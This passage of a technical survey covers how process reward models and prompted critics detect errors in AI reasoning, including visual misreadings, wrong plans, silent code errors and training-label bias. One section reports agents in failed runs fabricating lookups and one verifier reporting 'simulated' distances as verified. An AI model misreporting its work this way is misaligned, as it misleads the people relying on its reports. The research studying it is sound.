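The first formula is a geometric mean, so one unsupported claim brings the result close to zero. With support scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0, r is about 0.01, and the score of a visual step that the PRM had rated +0.8 drops to about +0.006.

The multiplier is always positive, so it can weaken a verdict but never reverse it. In the step-level test, a step counts as correct if its score is above 0, so a step with a score of +0.006 still passes. Any improvement on that test must therefore come from something other than the multiplier, probably the extractor's list, which the prompted critics also received as evidence.

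| Detector | Macro-F1 without the list of facts | Macro-F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, prompted | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' own PRM | 62.1 | 67.5 |

VisualPRM scored 62.0 on the same test. Qwen3-VL-235B, which had written the extractor's training examples, gained the most. It could evidently produce such lists itself, at least when given the correct solution, yet it judged steps much better when it received one. Reading the image and judging the step at the same time may be part of the difficulty.

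The PRM scored lower with a flawed list of facts than with no list at all. It scored 62.1 without a list, 59.8 with the facts shuffled, and 35.8 with many facts deleted. One possible reason for the larger drop is that the PRM treats anything missing from the list as false, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The multiplier does matter when the system ranks several solutions, because the ranking uses the size of each score. The ranking maps each score R to (R + 1)/2 and takes the geometric mean over the steps. At the low reliability in the example, a visual step that the PRM wrongly approved at +0.8 because of a misreading contributes 0.50 instead of 0.90, which is the intended effect. But a step that the PRM rightly rejected at −0.8 also contributes 0.50, up from 0.10, so the multiplier weakens correct rejections too.

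Using the full method to choose among eight solutions raised a 38-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of problems from 45.4 to 55.2 percent. Using VisualPRM raised it to 50.7 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two PRMs gave nearly the same accuracy, 41.7 and 41.4 percent.

Errors can still get through at each stage. The comparison accepts numbers that differ by less than 15 percent, so a claim that an angle is 70 degrees counts as supported if the extractor read 65. The extractor also lists some facts that the image doesn't support. When people checked its lists for 534 problems, they found that the image supported 82.2 percent of the listed facts, but only 73.8 percent of those about relations such as parallel lines. The extractor and the PRM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they may misread some images in the same way.

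The solving model can also fail to indicate that a step depends on the image. In an audit, this happened in 5.9 percent of image-dependent steps, with rates ranging from 10.6 percent for the smallest model to 1.2 percent for the largest.

In one successful case, the problem is to find where a graph is continuous but not differentiable, and the solution places a sharp corner at x = −2. The extractor placed the corner at x = 1, and the PRM rejected the solution's claim and the three steps that relied on it. In another case, a solution reaches the correct angle, 60 degrees, by treating three angles in a folded sheet of paper as the angles of one triangle, which the figure doesn't show. The PRM flagged the two false steps even though the final answer was correct.

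### PRMBench-V

VisualProcessBench gives one score for all errors. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRMBench-V, which gives separate scores for visual and other factual errors. It has 907 science and mathematics questions with images. For each question, GPT-4o wrote nine flawed reasoning chains, one for each error type, for a total of 8,163 test cases. Eight of the error types come from PRMBench, and the ninth is misperception of the image.

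In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of chains in which the detector flagged every wrong step and no others. The second is the average percentage of wrong steps it found.

| Error type | Gemini-1.5-pro, prompted | URSA-RM-8B, trained PRM | MM-PRM, trained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 18 / 58 | 22 / 65 | 25 / 65 |
| Confident hallucination | 26 / 70 | 28 / 64 | 29 / 66 |
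| Domain inconsistency | 76 / 88 | 7 / 10 | 9 / 13 |
| Visual misperception | 30 / 67 | 15 / 53 | 18 / 58 |
| Deception | 24 / 67 | 20 / 64 | 17 / 61 |
| Missing condition | 18 / 62 | 13 / 55 | 10 / 50 |
| Step contradiction | 38 / 74 | 14 / 31 | 15 / 31 |
| Circular logic | 51 / 87 | 25 / 50 | 2 / 16 |
| Redundancy | 21 / 79 | 5 / 23 | 2 / 16 |
| All types | 34 / 72 | 16 / 46 | 14 / 42 |

Chan and colleagues say that the strongest multimodal PRMs reach only about 30 percent accuracy, but they call any model that judges steps a PRM. The models that reached 30 percent were prompted general models such as Gemini-1.5-pro, which had the best overall result. The two detectors trained as PRMs reached about half that accuracy. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

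Both kinds of detector had help. The critics received a description of the error type to look for. The PRMs' lowest-scoring steps counted as flagged, with exactly as many flags as there were wrong steps. This makes the share of errors the PRMs found hard to interpret. If five of nine steps are wrong, flagging five at random finds 56 percent of the errors on average, so finding 65 percent of the false statements is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The exact matches are better evidence, because random flagging would get all five right only once in 126 attempts on average.

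The PRMs score very low on domain inconsistency, where a chain uses a rule that holds in other domains but not in the one at hand. Their rate of exact matches nearly equals the share of errors they found, which suggests that most of these chains contain a single wrong step. Picking one of nine steps at random would succeed 11 percent of the time, about as often as the PRMs did. They seem unable to recognize when a true fact is used in the wrong setting, at least in the cases GPT-4o wrote.

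The critics' lead on this type comes partly from the description they were given. When Chan and colleagues withheld it and asked the models to name the error type themselves, exact matches on domain inconsistency fell from 69 to 39 percent for InternVL-3-78B and from 71 to 50 percent for Gemma-3-27B. Both still did far better than the trained PRMs.

For visual misperceptions, the description made little difference or hurt. Without it, InternVL-3-78B improved from 14 to 18 percent and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 11 to 21 percent, while Gemma-3-27B fell from 24 to 23 percent. Defining the error types greatly improved detection of omissions in the study of moral judgments, but telling a model to look for a misread image doesn't help it read the image correctly.

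## Wrong plans carried out correctly

A planning error occurs when a solver understands the problem and calculates correctly but uses a method that doesn't answer the question. None of the benchmarks compared earlier reports a separate detection rate for planning errors, so the evidence comes from smaller studies and from work on AI agents.

### What counts as a wrong plan

A cyclist rides to a village at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 20 km/h. If the village is 60 km away, the ride takes 2 hours out and 3 hours back, so the average speed for the whole trip is 120 km divided by 5 hours, or 24 km/h. Any other distance gives the same average.

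| Fault | Solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | (30 + 20) / 2 = 25. | 25 km/h |
| Misread question | The question asks how much faster the ride out was. 30 − 20 = 10. | 10 km/h |
| Harmless detour | 30 km/h is 500 meters a minute, but that doesn't help. Take 60 km each way. 2 + 3 = 5 hours, and 120 / 5 = 24. | 24 km/h |
| Good plan abandoned | Take 60 km each way. The ride out takes 2 hours. But the problem gives no distance, so average the speeds instead. (30 + 20) / 2 = 25. | 25 km/h |

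Averaging the speeds would be right if the cyclist spent equal time in each direction. A detector can catch the error here only if it has learned how average speed works or solves the problem itself. It can catch the misread question just by checking the problem statement.

Published schemes don't always separate these two errors. In *MathDebugger* (2025), annotators mark a logic error if the first equation is wrong, and a computational error if it is right but the arithmetic that follows is wrong. Both 25 and 10 km/h would be logic errors under this rule. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, does separate them. It counts a failure as a planning error only if the agent perceived the screen correctly, and treats a misread screen as a perception error.

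An agent can also understand its task and still pursue the wrong goal. In an example from *CocoaBench* (2026), an agent has to solve a sliding puzzle in as few moves as possible and submit a code that depends on the exact sequence of moves. It finds the shortest solution, 28 moves, but plays it in a browser session that already contains its exploratory moves, so the code is wrong. *CocoaBench* calls this goal displacement and groups it with flawed strategies as a planning error.

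The harmless detour is clumsy but correct. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) has a class for choosing the wrong procedure and deliberately leaves out answers that are correct but suboptimal. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, define the difference formally for puzzles and transport problems in which a program can compute the best plan. They score each move from 0 to 1:

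| Kind of move | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The rules don't allow the move in the current position | 0 |
| Dead end | The rules allow it, but it puts the goal out of reach | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The best plan from the new position returns to an earlier one | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The rules allow it, but it belongs to no best plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | It belongs to at least one best plan | 1 |

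A dead end is the closest match to a wrong plan. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the rules let a player push a box into a corner, but the player can never get it out. Written mathematics rarely has such dead ends, because a solver can discard an equation and start again. Averaging the cyclist's speeds becomes an error only when the solver accepts 25 as the answer. A detector that scores each step as it arrives therefore can't always distinguish a wrong plan from a detour.

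Abandoning a good plan is a different mistake, often called underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that a notable share of wrong answers from reasoning models begin with a correct line of thought that the model drops before finishing. *SmartSwitch* (2025) points out that switching is not a fault in itself, since some lines of thought do not lead to a solution. *SteadyThought* (2026) defines the fault by comparing the continuation in which the model completes a promising thought with the one in which it switches away. A detector receives only the continuation that the model wrote, and it may find no false line before the switch.

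### Why a check can miss a wrong plan

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, explains why wrong plans escape detection. The explanation amounts to a short argument:

1. A check of a chain against itself can detect an error only if the error leaves a mark inside the chain, such as a false equation, an unused number or a number from nowhere.
2. A wrong plan carried out correctly may leave no such mark.
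3. A check of this kind can therefore miss a wrong plan.

The first premise is true almost by definition if the check reads only the chain. A PRM also reads the problem, so it could in principle work out which method the problem needs. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much PRMs depend on the problem. In one experiment, a PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B chose the best of eight solutions written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

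| What the PRM received | Average accuracy on four sets of problems (percent) |
|---|---|
| No PRM, one solution per problem | 24.8 |
| Solutions with their own problem | 33.0 |
| Solutions without any problem | 31.1 |
| Solutions with a different problem | 23.2 |

The PRM kept about three-quarters of its benefit when the problem was removed from its input. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent. But the drop in benefit when the problem was replaced with a different one shows that the PRM does use the problem when one is provided. Solutions also tend to repeat much of the problem, so removing it may take away little information.

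Still, a solution to a different problem is easier to notice than a wrong method. The averaged speeds come from the right problem and fit its topic. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that PRMs tend to reward fluency and local plausibility, and a wrong plan carried out correctly can have both.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the plan and on what the check looks for. The line (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 is true, uses both numbers and gives a speed between 20 and 30 km/h. The egg trace that ends in $82 also contains only true equations, but it leaves 41 eggs to sell when the ducks laid 16. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists five checks that a verifier can make. Done competently, they would give these results:

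| Check | Egg trace, $82 | Cyclist, 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the equation from the problem | Caught: nothing calls for 16 × 3 | Caught: average speed is total distance divided by total time |
| Check the unit and size of the answer | Caught: $82 is too much for 16 eggs at $2 each | Missed |
| Check that the solution uses each condition where needed | Caught: it uses the 3 eggs twice | Caught: it never uses "the same road" |
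| Substitute the answer back into the problem | Caught: $82 would require selling 41 eggs | Caught: 120 km at 25 km/h takes 4.8 hours instead of 5 |
| Solve the problem by another route | Caught: $18 | Caught: 24 km/h |

All five checks use the problem as well as the chain, so the argument still holds for a check that uses only the chain. It doesn't follow that wrong plans are undetectable. Extra checking can also introduce errors. *Think Again or Think Longer?* describes cases in which verification replaced a correct short answer with a plausible wrong one.

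Wrong plans are harder to miss in proofs, because the problem states the conclusion and a wrong method usually can't reach it without a gap or a false step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorts the flawed proofs that two prompted critics accepted by type of error. Of the 112 that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 had strategy errors, all of them misreadings of the problem. Of the 251 that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted, 34 had strategy errors, 33 of them misreadings. Unjustified leaps were the largest group for both critics. These counts cover only the errors the critics missed, so they don't give detection rates, and wrong plans may have been rare in the test.

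### Wrong plans in grade-school problems

Hegde measured the problem in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an openly available model from 2023. It solved 27.8 percent of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K on the first attempt. A program extracted the equations from each solution, and an algebra system checked them. In 67.1 percent of the wrong solutions, every equation was true.

Hegde used rules to classify 1,068 failures on training problems, of which 23.8 percent were classified as wrong plans and 23.7 percent as misread questions. The other failures included calculation errors, missing intermediate results, algebra that the model never solved and text that broke off.

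The detector in this study is a small classifier that gives each solution a single score. It combines word frequencies with four signals:

- the share of equations that are true
- the overlap between the numbers in the problem and those in the solution
- whether the solution ever computes the quantity that the problem asks for
- whether each step uses only numbers that the problem gave or an earlier step produced

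Hegde trained the detector on 2,568 solutions to predict whether the final answer was wrong. On the test problems, it scored a randomly chosen wrong solution higher than a randomly chosen correct one 74.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 540 solutions, of which 473 were wrong. It caught about half of all the wrong solutions and mistakenly flagged 18.3 percent of the correct ones.

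The detector did much worse on wrong plans, flagging only 12 percent of them, compared with 28 percent of solutions that misread the question. It also flagged 18.3 percent of correct solutions, so a flag makes a misread question somewhat more likely but a wrong plan less likely. With 180 wrong plans in the comparison, the gap between 12 and 18.3 percent is close to what chance could produce. The result is good evidence that the detector can't find wrong plans, but weaker evidence that it systematically flags them less often than correct solutions.

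The egg trace shows how the detector can miss a wrong plan. Its equations are all true, and it uses every number in the problem. Each step builds on a given or derived value, and the last one computes an amount of money, as the problem requires. The detector scored it 0.581, below the threshold of 0.683. Three of the four signals compare the solution with the problem, but none of them tests whether 16 × 3 makes sense or whether 41 eggs could be left.

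The definition of the class also lowers the detection rate. Hegde counts a solution as a wrong plan only if its arithmetic is sound, so wrong plans with arithmetic errors, which the detector could catch most easily, fall into another class. Correct solutions aren't filtered this way, and some may contain a false equation that the model later corrected or never used. That could explain why the detector flags correct solutions more often than wrong plans.

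### Changing one number and asking again

Hegde also tried a test that looks for evidence outside the chain:

1. Turn the solution into a short program by replacing the problem's numbers with variables. The egg trace becomes price × (eggs laid × eggs eaten − eggs eaten − eggs baked).
2. Change one number in the problem and run the program to get the answer that the solution's method would give.
3. Ask the same model to solve the changed problem.
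4. If the two answers match, the test supports the solution. If they differ, it refutes the solution.

The test needs no correct answer. The last column below is only for comparison.

| Change to the egg problem | Program's answer | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises from $2 to $5 | $205 | $450 | $45 |
| Eggs laid rise from 16 to 32 | $178 | $72 | $50 |

Both changes refute the egg trace, although the model's new answers are wrong too. A mismatch means the model either didn't follow the same procedure again or made a mistake in following it. It doesn't directly show that the original procedure was wrong.

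Of the 1,319 problems, 937 had a suitable number to change. The number had to appear exactly once in the problem and affect the result, and the problem had to still make sense after the change. The results cover the 847 of these problems whose first solution had a readable answer.

| Solutions | Flagged by the small detector (percent) | Refuted by the changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 12 | 140 of 180 (78 percent) |
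| Misread question | 28 | 157 of 185 (85 percent) |
| Correct | 18.3 | 122 of 268 (45.5 percent) |

The test catches far more wrong plans, but a refutation is weak evidence because the test also refutes nearly half of the correct solutions. A refutation multiplies the odds of a wrong plan by about 1.7. Support is more informative, since 60.6 percent of the solutions that the test supported were correct, compared with 31.6 percent of all those tested.

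Hegde attributes the false refutations to the model's unreliability, since it solved only 28.6 percent of the changed problems. That unreliability probably also explains some of the true refutations. When a solution has a good plan but one calculation error, the program redoes the arithmetic and should predict the correct answer to the changed problem, so a refutation means that the model got the changed problem wrong. Yet the test refuted 69 of the 83 solutions with calculation errors, a higher share than for wrong plans. The test therefore partly measures whether the model can solve this sort of problem at all.

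The test misses a wrong plan when the model applies the same plan to the changed problem, because the two answers then match and the test supports the solution. It failed to refute 40 of the 180 wrong plans, the highest miss rate of any error class. Hegde did not test a stronger model, which should produce fewer false refutations. But if that model's remaining errors are more consistent, the test would miss more of them.

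### Naming a wrong plan is easier than flagging it

A second classifier in the same study identifies the type of failure. It recognized 69.2 percent of wrong plans on training problems that were not used to fit it, which seems hard to reconcile with a detector that flags 12 percent of them.

Sound arithmetic makes a wrong plan easier for a classifier to name but harder for a detector to catch. The classifier names the failure in a solution already known to be wrong, so sound arithmetic is evidence of a wrong plan because it makes a calculation error unlikely. The detector has to distinguish wrong plans from correct solutions, which also have sound arithmetic.

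The 69.2 percent may also overstate the classifier's ability. The class labels came from rules applied to the equations and numbers in each solution, and the classifier had similar information, so part of its task was to reproduce those rules. It recognized only 38.2 percent of misread questions.

Even a correct flag was of little use to this model. If a system replaces every flagged answer with a second attempt, it gains correct answers only if

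precision > D / (R + D)

where R is the share of flagged wrong answers that the second attempt repairs, and D is the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. Here R was 12.3 percent and D was 74.6 percent, so the detector needed a precision of 85.9 percent. It had 87.6 percent. The second attempts repaired 58 answers and spoiled 50, a net gain of 8 problems out of 1,319. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained about 66. At most 16 percent of the failures had a correct beginning that a repair could keep, so most second attempts had to start from scratch.

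These detection rates come from one weak model, one set of problems and a classifier far smaller than any PRM in this report. The study didn't test a PRM or a prompted critic for comparison. The ReasonEval-7B case from PRMBench fits the same pattern, since that PRM accepted a useless plan and three true equations before flagging a false one. But one case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and a PRM with more mathematical knowledge might recognize that averaging speeds is a common mistake.

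### Code that runs and gives a wrong result

Agents that analyze data write code, run it and read the output. Error messages reveal some of their mistakes. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies "silent errors", in which the code runs normally but a logical flaw makes the result wrong.

In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map of proposed roads and deforestation. The code ran and saved the image, but the zone was missing. A PRM marked the step as correct. The plan may have been fine, so a silent error isn't always a planning error. But the two are hard to detect for a similar reason, because the text and code can look right while the evidence of the error is in a result that the PRM never opens.

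Besides passing silent errors, PRMs penalized errors that the agent could recover from. For example, an agent that guesses a wrong column name gets an error message, looks at the data and corrects itself. Qiu and colleagues found that PRMs often gave such steps low scores even when the agent went on to reach the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues then trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter detector that can run its own code and inspect files, images and documents before it scores a step. Correct steps score 1, correctable errors 0.5 and irrecoverable errors 0. The table shows the accuracy on DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks, when each method chose among 16 attempts by the same agent.

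| Method | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.1 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 34.0 |
| GenPRM-32B | 34.2 |
| DataPRM without running code | 38.9 |
| DataPRM running code, without the middle score | 39.8 |
| Full DataPRM | 40.9 |

The general PRMs did worse than taking the most common answer. Qwen's detector reached 31.3 percent accuracy when choosing from 8 attempts but did worse with 16, so more choice led it to pick more wrong answers. This is consistent with a detector that rewards solutions for looking sound.

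Running code directly checks for silent errors, but it accounts for only about one point of DataPRM's lead. The middle score adds about one more point. DataPRM already had most of its lead over the general PRMs when it reasoned only in words. These figures measure the choice of final answers, which DataPRM could improve by not penalizing useful detours as well as by catching silent errors.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

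An agent with a wrong plan often runs into evidence against it, such as a search that finds nothing, a page that shows a different figure or a colleague's message that contradicts an assumption. The record of its work can therefore contain signs of the error that a solution to a grade-school problem would lack. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They are a different team from the one that wrote *Grounding the Score*.

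One study covered 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or code. The analysis covered, for each run, where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it before the failure, and how the agents responded. The largest group of errors, 42 percent, were wrong decisions that an agent made despite having adequate information, which are close to planning errors. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up.

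In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

The detector in the GSM8K study missed wrong plans because it lacked the information to recognize them, whereas these agents usually had the information but didn't act on it. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74 percent of the runs, but they did not rerun the agents with such a model.

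An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan, in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error after being restored.

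The 72 percent isn't a detection rate, because all the runs had failed and contradictory evidence is easier to recognize once the outcome is known. Successful runs may also contain messages that seem to contradict a correct belief. A detector that reacted to all such messages would raise false alarms, and nobody can say how many without a comparison group of successful runs.

The annotations are also uncertain because Claude, a language model, made them, and the study didn't measure agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. The closest check is a comparison with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59 percent of these runs. In 37 runs, Claude placed it earlier than the human label, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan and the step people had marked only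 followed from it.

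## How training decides which errors a detector catches

A process reward model (PRM) learns what counts as an error from its training labels. If steps with a missing condition are labeled correct, the PRM learns to accept such steps. Better labels can fix these misses. Other misses remain after training on thousands of labeled examples, because the detector lacks a fact or can't work out what a complete argument would contain.

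### Where step labels come from

| Source | How it works | Errors it can mark | Errors it tends to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | People mark each step, for example as good, neutral or bad | Any class that the annotators recognize | Subtle errors, and anything their instructions don't count as an error |
| Continuations | A model finishes the solution several times from the step, and the share of right answers becomes the label | Any error that leads to wrong answers, including a wrong plan | Slips that the model repairs, skipped arguments, redundancy |
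| A stronger model's verdict | A model reads the step and judges it | Any class that the model recognizes and its prompt asks about | The model's own blind spots |
| Formal checker | A program applies exact rules | Illegal moves, dead ends, false equations | Anything outside the rules, such as a false fact about medicine |

Human labels are expensive and still contain mistakes. Pisano and Navigli point out that the annotators of PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled set, qualified by matching reference labels more than 75 percent of the time. Labels from a model are cheaper, but they depend on the prompt. A prompt that defined the error types helped a critic find far more omissions in moral judgments, and a labeling prompt probably affects training labels in the same way.

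A developer can also have a language model insert errors into correct reasoning chains, as in MedPRMBench. A PRM trained on these chains learns what inserted errors look like, and these may differ from the errors models make on their own.

### Judging a step by what follows

With continuations, the score of a step is

score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

Suppose a model writes eight continuations from each step below, and a step counts as correct if at least half of them succeed. The first two steps come from the cyclist and shop problems, and the counts are made up.

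| Step | What is wrong with it | Right answers out of 8 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 | The plan, though the equation is true | 2 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| 24 × 17 = 418 | The multiplication | 6 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A sound first step in a very hard problem | Nothing | 1 | 0.125 | Wrong |

The first label usefully flags a bad plan that checking the equation would miss. In the second row, the false equation gets a good label because six continuations repaired the slip. The third row shows a known weakness of the method. In describing earlier work on medical PRMs, Zheng and colleagues note that such labels undervalue sound early steps that don't happen to lead to the right answer.

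All three labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model might drop the averaged speeds and start again, so the bad plan would be labeled "correct". It would also repair more slips. If a single success were enough to pass a step, all three steps would pass.

Redundant steps and missing justifications rarely change the answer, so labelling steps by their continuations rarely identifies these errors. In the class-size problem, a solution that states without justification that the size is one more than a multiple of 12 will normally still reach the right answer. This may be one reason PRMs do badly on redundancy, circular logic and missing conditions in PRMBench. The scores of Math-Shepherd-7B, which learned from continuations alone, can't be used to test this explanation because they are near or below 50 on every type of error.

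Some developers combine two sources of labels. For part of their training data, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, kept a continuation label only if a second model's verdict agreed with it. The false multiplication is therefore dropped from the training set if the second model marks it wrong, and the averaged speeds are dropped if it marks them correct. The filter makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can remove the steps that would train a PRM to recognize bad plans that look valid.

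A PRM can also be trained without step labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a model only on judgments of whole responses, with extra training terms that make the model's score at every token predict its own final score. One test response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the next numbers, which are correct.

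That recovery makes sense because the score is meant to forecast the final outcome. Nikulkov says explicitly that it doesn't measure the quality of the text so far. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter version trained on mathematics scored 44.9, while a PRM with step labels scored 78.3. The PRM is nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole gap.

### Leaving one error type out

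The most direct evidence on labels comes from MedPRMBench. Zheng and colleagues trained one PRM without any of the questions whose corrupted chain contained a given type of error. They trained a second PRM on the same number of questions, including most or many of those whose corrupted chain contained that error. They matched the questions removed from the two sets by source, severity, chain length and number of errors.

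The changes below are the second PRM's results minus the first's, in percentage points. The last column gives the detection rate of the PRM trained on all 6,870 questions.

| Error type | Training questions with this type | Change in detection rate | Change in share of correct chains with a false alarm | Detection rate after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed safety check | 1,420 | +20.2 | +1.6 | 68.8 |
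| Replaced medical fact | 4,262 | +10.1 | +1.3 | 67.2 |
| Deleted prerequisite | 1,107 | +7.4 | +1.3 | 53.4 |
| Reversed order of events or causes | 1,314 | +6.1 | +0.4 | 73.6 |
| Contradiction | 1,487 | −2.6 | +0.5 | 71.3 |

Detectors seem to overlook missed safety checks largely because they lack labeled examples of them. If the fully trained PRM is a fair guide, training on examples of this error removed about two-fifths of the misses. For deleted prerequisites, the same estimate is about one-seventh. The fully trained PRM was trained on more than a thousand questions with a deleted prerequisite and still missed nearly half of these errors in the test. More examples might help, since this type had the fewest of the five, but the small gain so far suggests that much of the difficulty has another cause.

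Replaced facts are a clearer case of errors that a PRM keeps missing despite training. More than 60 percent of the training questions contained a replaced fact, yet the PRM missed a third of these errors. A label can teach a PRM that a certain statement about one drug is false, but not whether a statement about a different drug is true.

The negative result for contradictions doesn't show that examples of contradictions are useless, let alone harmful. Only 9 of the 1,487 questions with a contradiction had no other type of error, so removing all 1,487 also removed many other errors. The remaining questions may also have taught the PRM to compare steps, because an altered number or an invented test result often conflicts with something else in the text. Types are mixed in the other four rows too, so none of the gains can be attributed entirely to the named type.

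Some of the gains may come from the PRMs flagging more steps overall, since false alarms rose slightly in every row. Zheng and colleagues also measured the chance that each PRM scored a random wrong step below a random correct one, which doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. Training on examples of safety errors raised this by only 0.2 points, and training on examples of deleted prerequisites raised it by 0.55. The PRM trained without safety errors may already have scored many of them fairly low, but not low enough to flag them. However, the measure covers every wrong step in a chain that contains the error type being tested, including steps with other errors, so it could obscure a real improvement on that type.

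### Physician review of the labels

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs three times with the corrections from physician review and three times without them. The table gives averages in percent.

| Training labels | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged, in corrupted chains | Correct chains with any false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without physician review | 70.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
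| With physician review | 76.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Review raised the detection rate by 6.6 points and cut false alarms on fully correct chains by more than half, although it made the PRM slightly harsher on the correct steps of corrupted chains. Ranking also improved by 0.8 points, so the gain doesn't come only from a change of threshold.

A PRM trained on the reviewed labels had an advantage in this comparison because the test labels went through the same review. It could learn the reviewers' conventions as well as more accurate medical knowledge. Language models also affected the labels, since a physician's correction stood only if at least two of three models supported it.

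### Redundancy, and what training carries over

Some detectors may miss redundant steps because their training data had no labels for redundancy. On PRMBench, mathematics PRMs flag redundant steps hardly more often than correct ones. The medical PRM, which trained on examples of redundancy, caught 94.6 percent of the redundant steps in its own test. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different subjects, base models and ways of inserting the redundant steps.

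The same medical PRM also scored 52.8 on redundancy in PRMBench, its lowest score for any error type there. So it may have learned what the inserted steps in medical chains look like, but it didn't learn a general ability to notice that a step adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues found that some errors can be detected from their wording. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. On steps matched for length and position, it ranked a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one 75.2 percent of the time.

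Some of what the medical PRM learned carried over to mathematics. It caught only 24.7 percent of the errors on PRMBench, but the model it started from caught about 8 percent at the same false alarm rate. The base model also matters. A Llama model trained on the same medical data scored slightly higher than the Qwen model on the medical test (87.2 to 86.6) but much lower on ProcessBench (25.2 to 55.3).

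### The bias toward approving plausible steps

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed all the inserted errors and trained a PRM on correct chains alone. It marked every step in the test as correct. Real training sets contain errors, but often far fewer wrong steps than correct ones, because even a failed solution usually starts well. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) reports that only 14.2 percent of the solutions in PRM800K are fully correct, but 73.1 percent of the steps are correct.

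The usual training method, cross-entropy, adjusts each score toward 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. A PRM that can't tell correct steps from wrong ones does best by giving every step the average label, 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, it then approves every step. A step scores below 0.5 only if the evidence in it favors "wrong" by more than 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.7 to 1.

An obviously false equation easily gives a detector enough evidence to flag an error, but a missing condition gives only weak evidence. An unbalanced training set should therefore reduce detection most for the types of error that are already hard to detect.

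*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proposes a remedy called PRISM, which trains on pairs. Each pair has the same problem and the same opening steps, followed by one good next step and one bad one. The training loss depends only on the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad)

Here σ again maps a number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is largest when the bad step scores higher than the good one. Training begins with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to pairs whose scores are closer.

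To get more pairs without new human labels, the method takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a bad next step. In the cyclist problem, "120 / 5 = 24" is true, but it comes too early if no earlier step has established the 5 hours. This trains the PRM to score a step on whether it follows from the steps before it.

The table gives PRMBench results for training that starts from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The small set has about 12,000 pairs. The large set adds the early steps and has about 132,000.

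| Further training | Wrong steps flagged (percent) | Correct steps flagged (percent) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Standard method, large set | 33.5 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| Pairs, small set | 38.9 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| Pairs, small set, easy pairs first | 39.4 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| PRISM: pairs, large set, easy pairs first | 52.9 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

PRISM caught far more errors than the original PRM but raised about three times as many false alarms. A flag from the original PRM multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by about 7, compared with about 4 for a flag from PRISM. However, PRISM's approval is better evidence that a step is correct. The original PRM is therefore preferable for producing a short list of likely errors, and PRISM is preferable for avoiding rewarding bad steps.

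The gains by category mostly fit the idea that the bias hides subtle errors. After the last round of training, the PRMScore had risen by 11.0 points for circular logic, 4.7 for missing conditions and 4.4 for redundancy. It barely changed for contradictions (+0.1) and fell by 2.9 for confident hallucinations, the category the original PRM caught best. The early steps seem to explain little of the gain on missing conditions, because pairs from the small set had already produced 4.2 of the 4.7 points.

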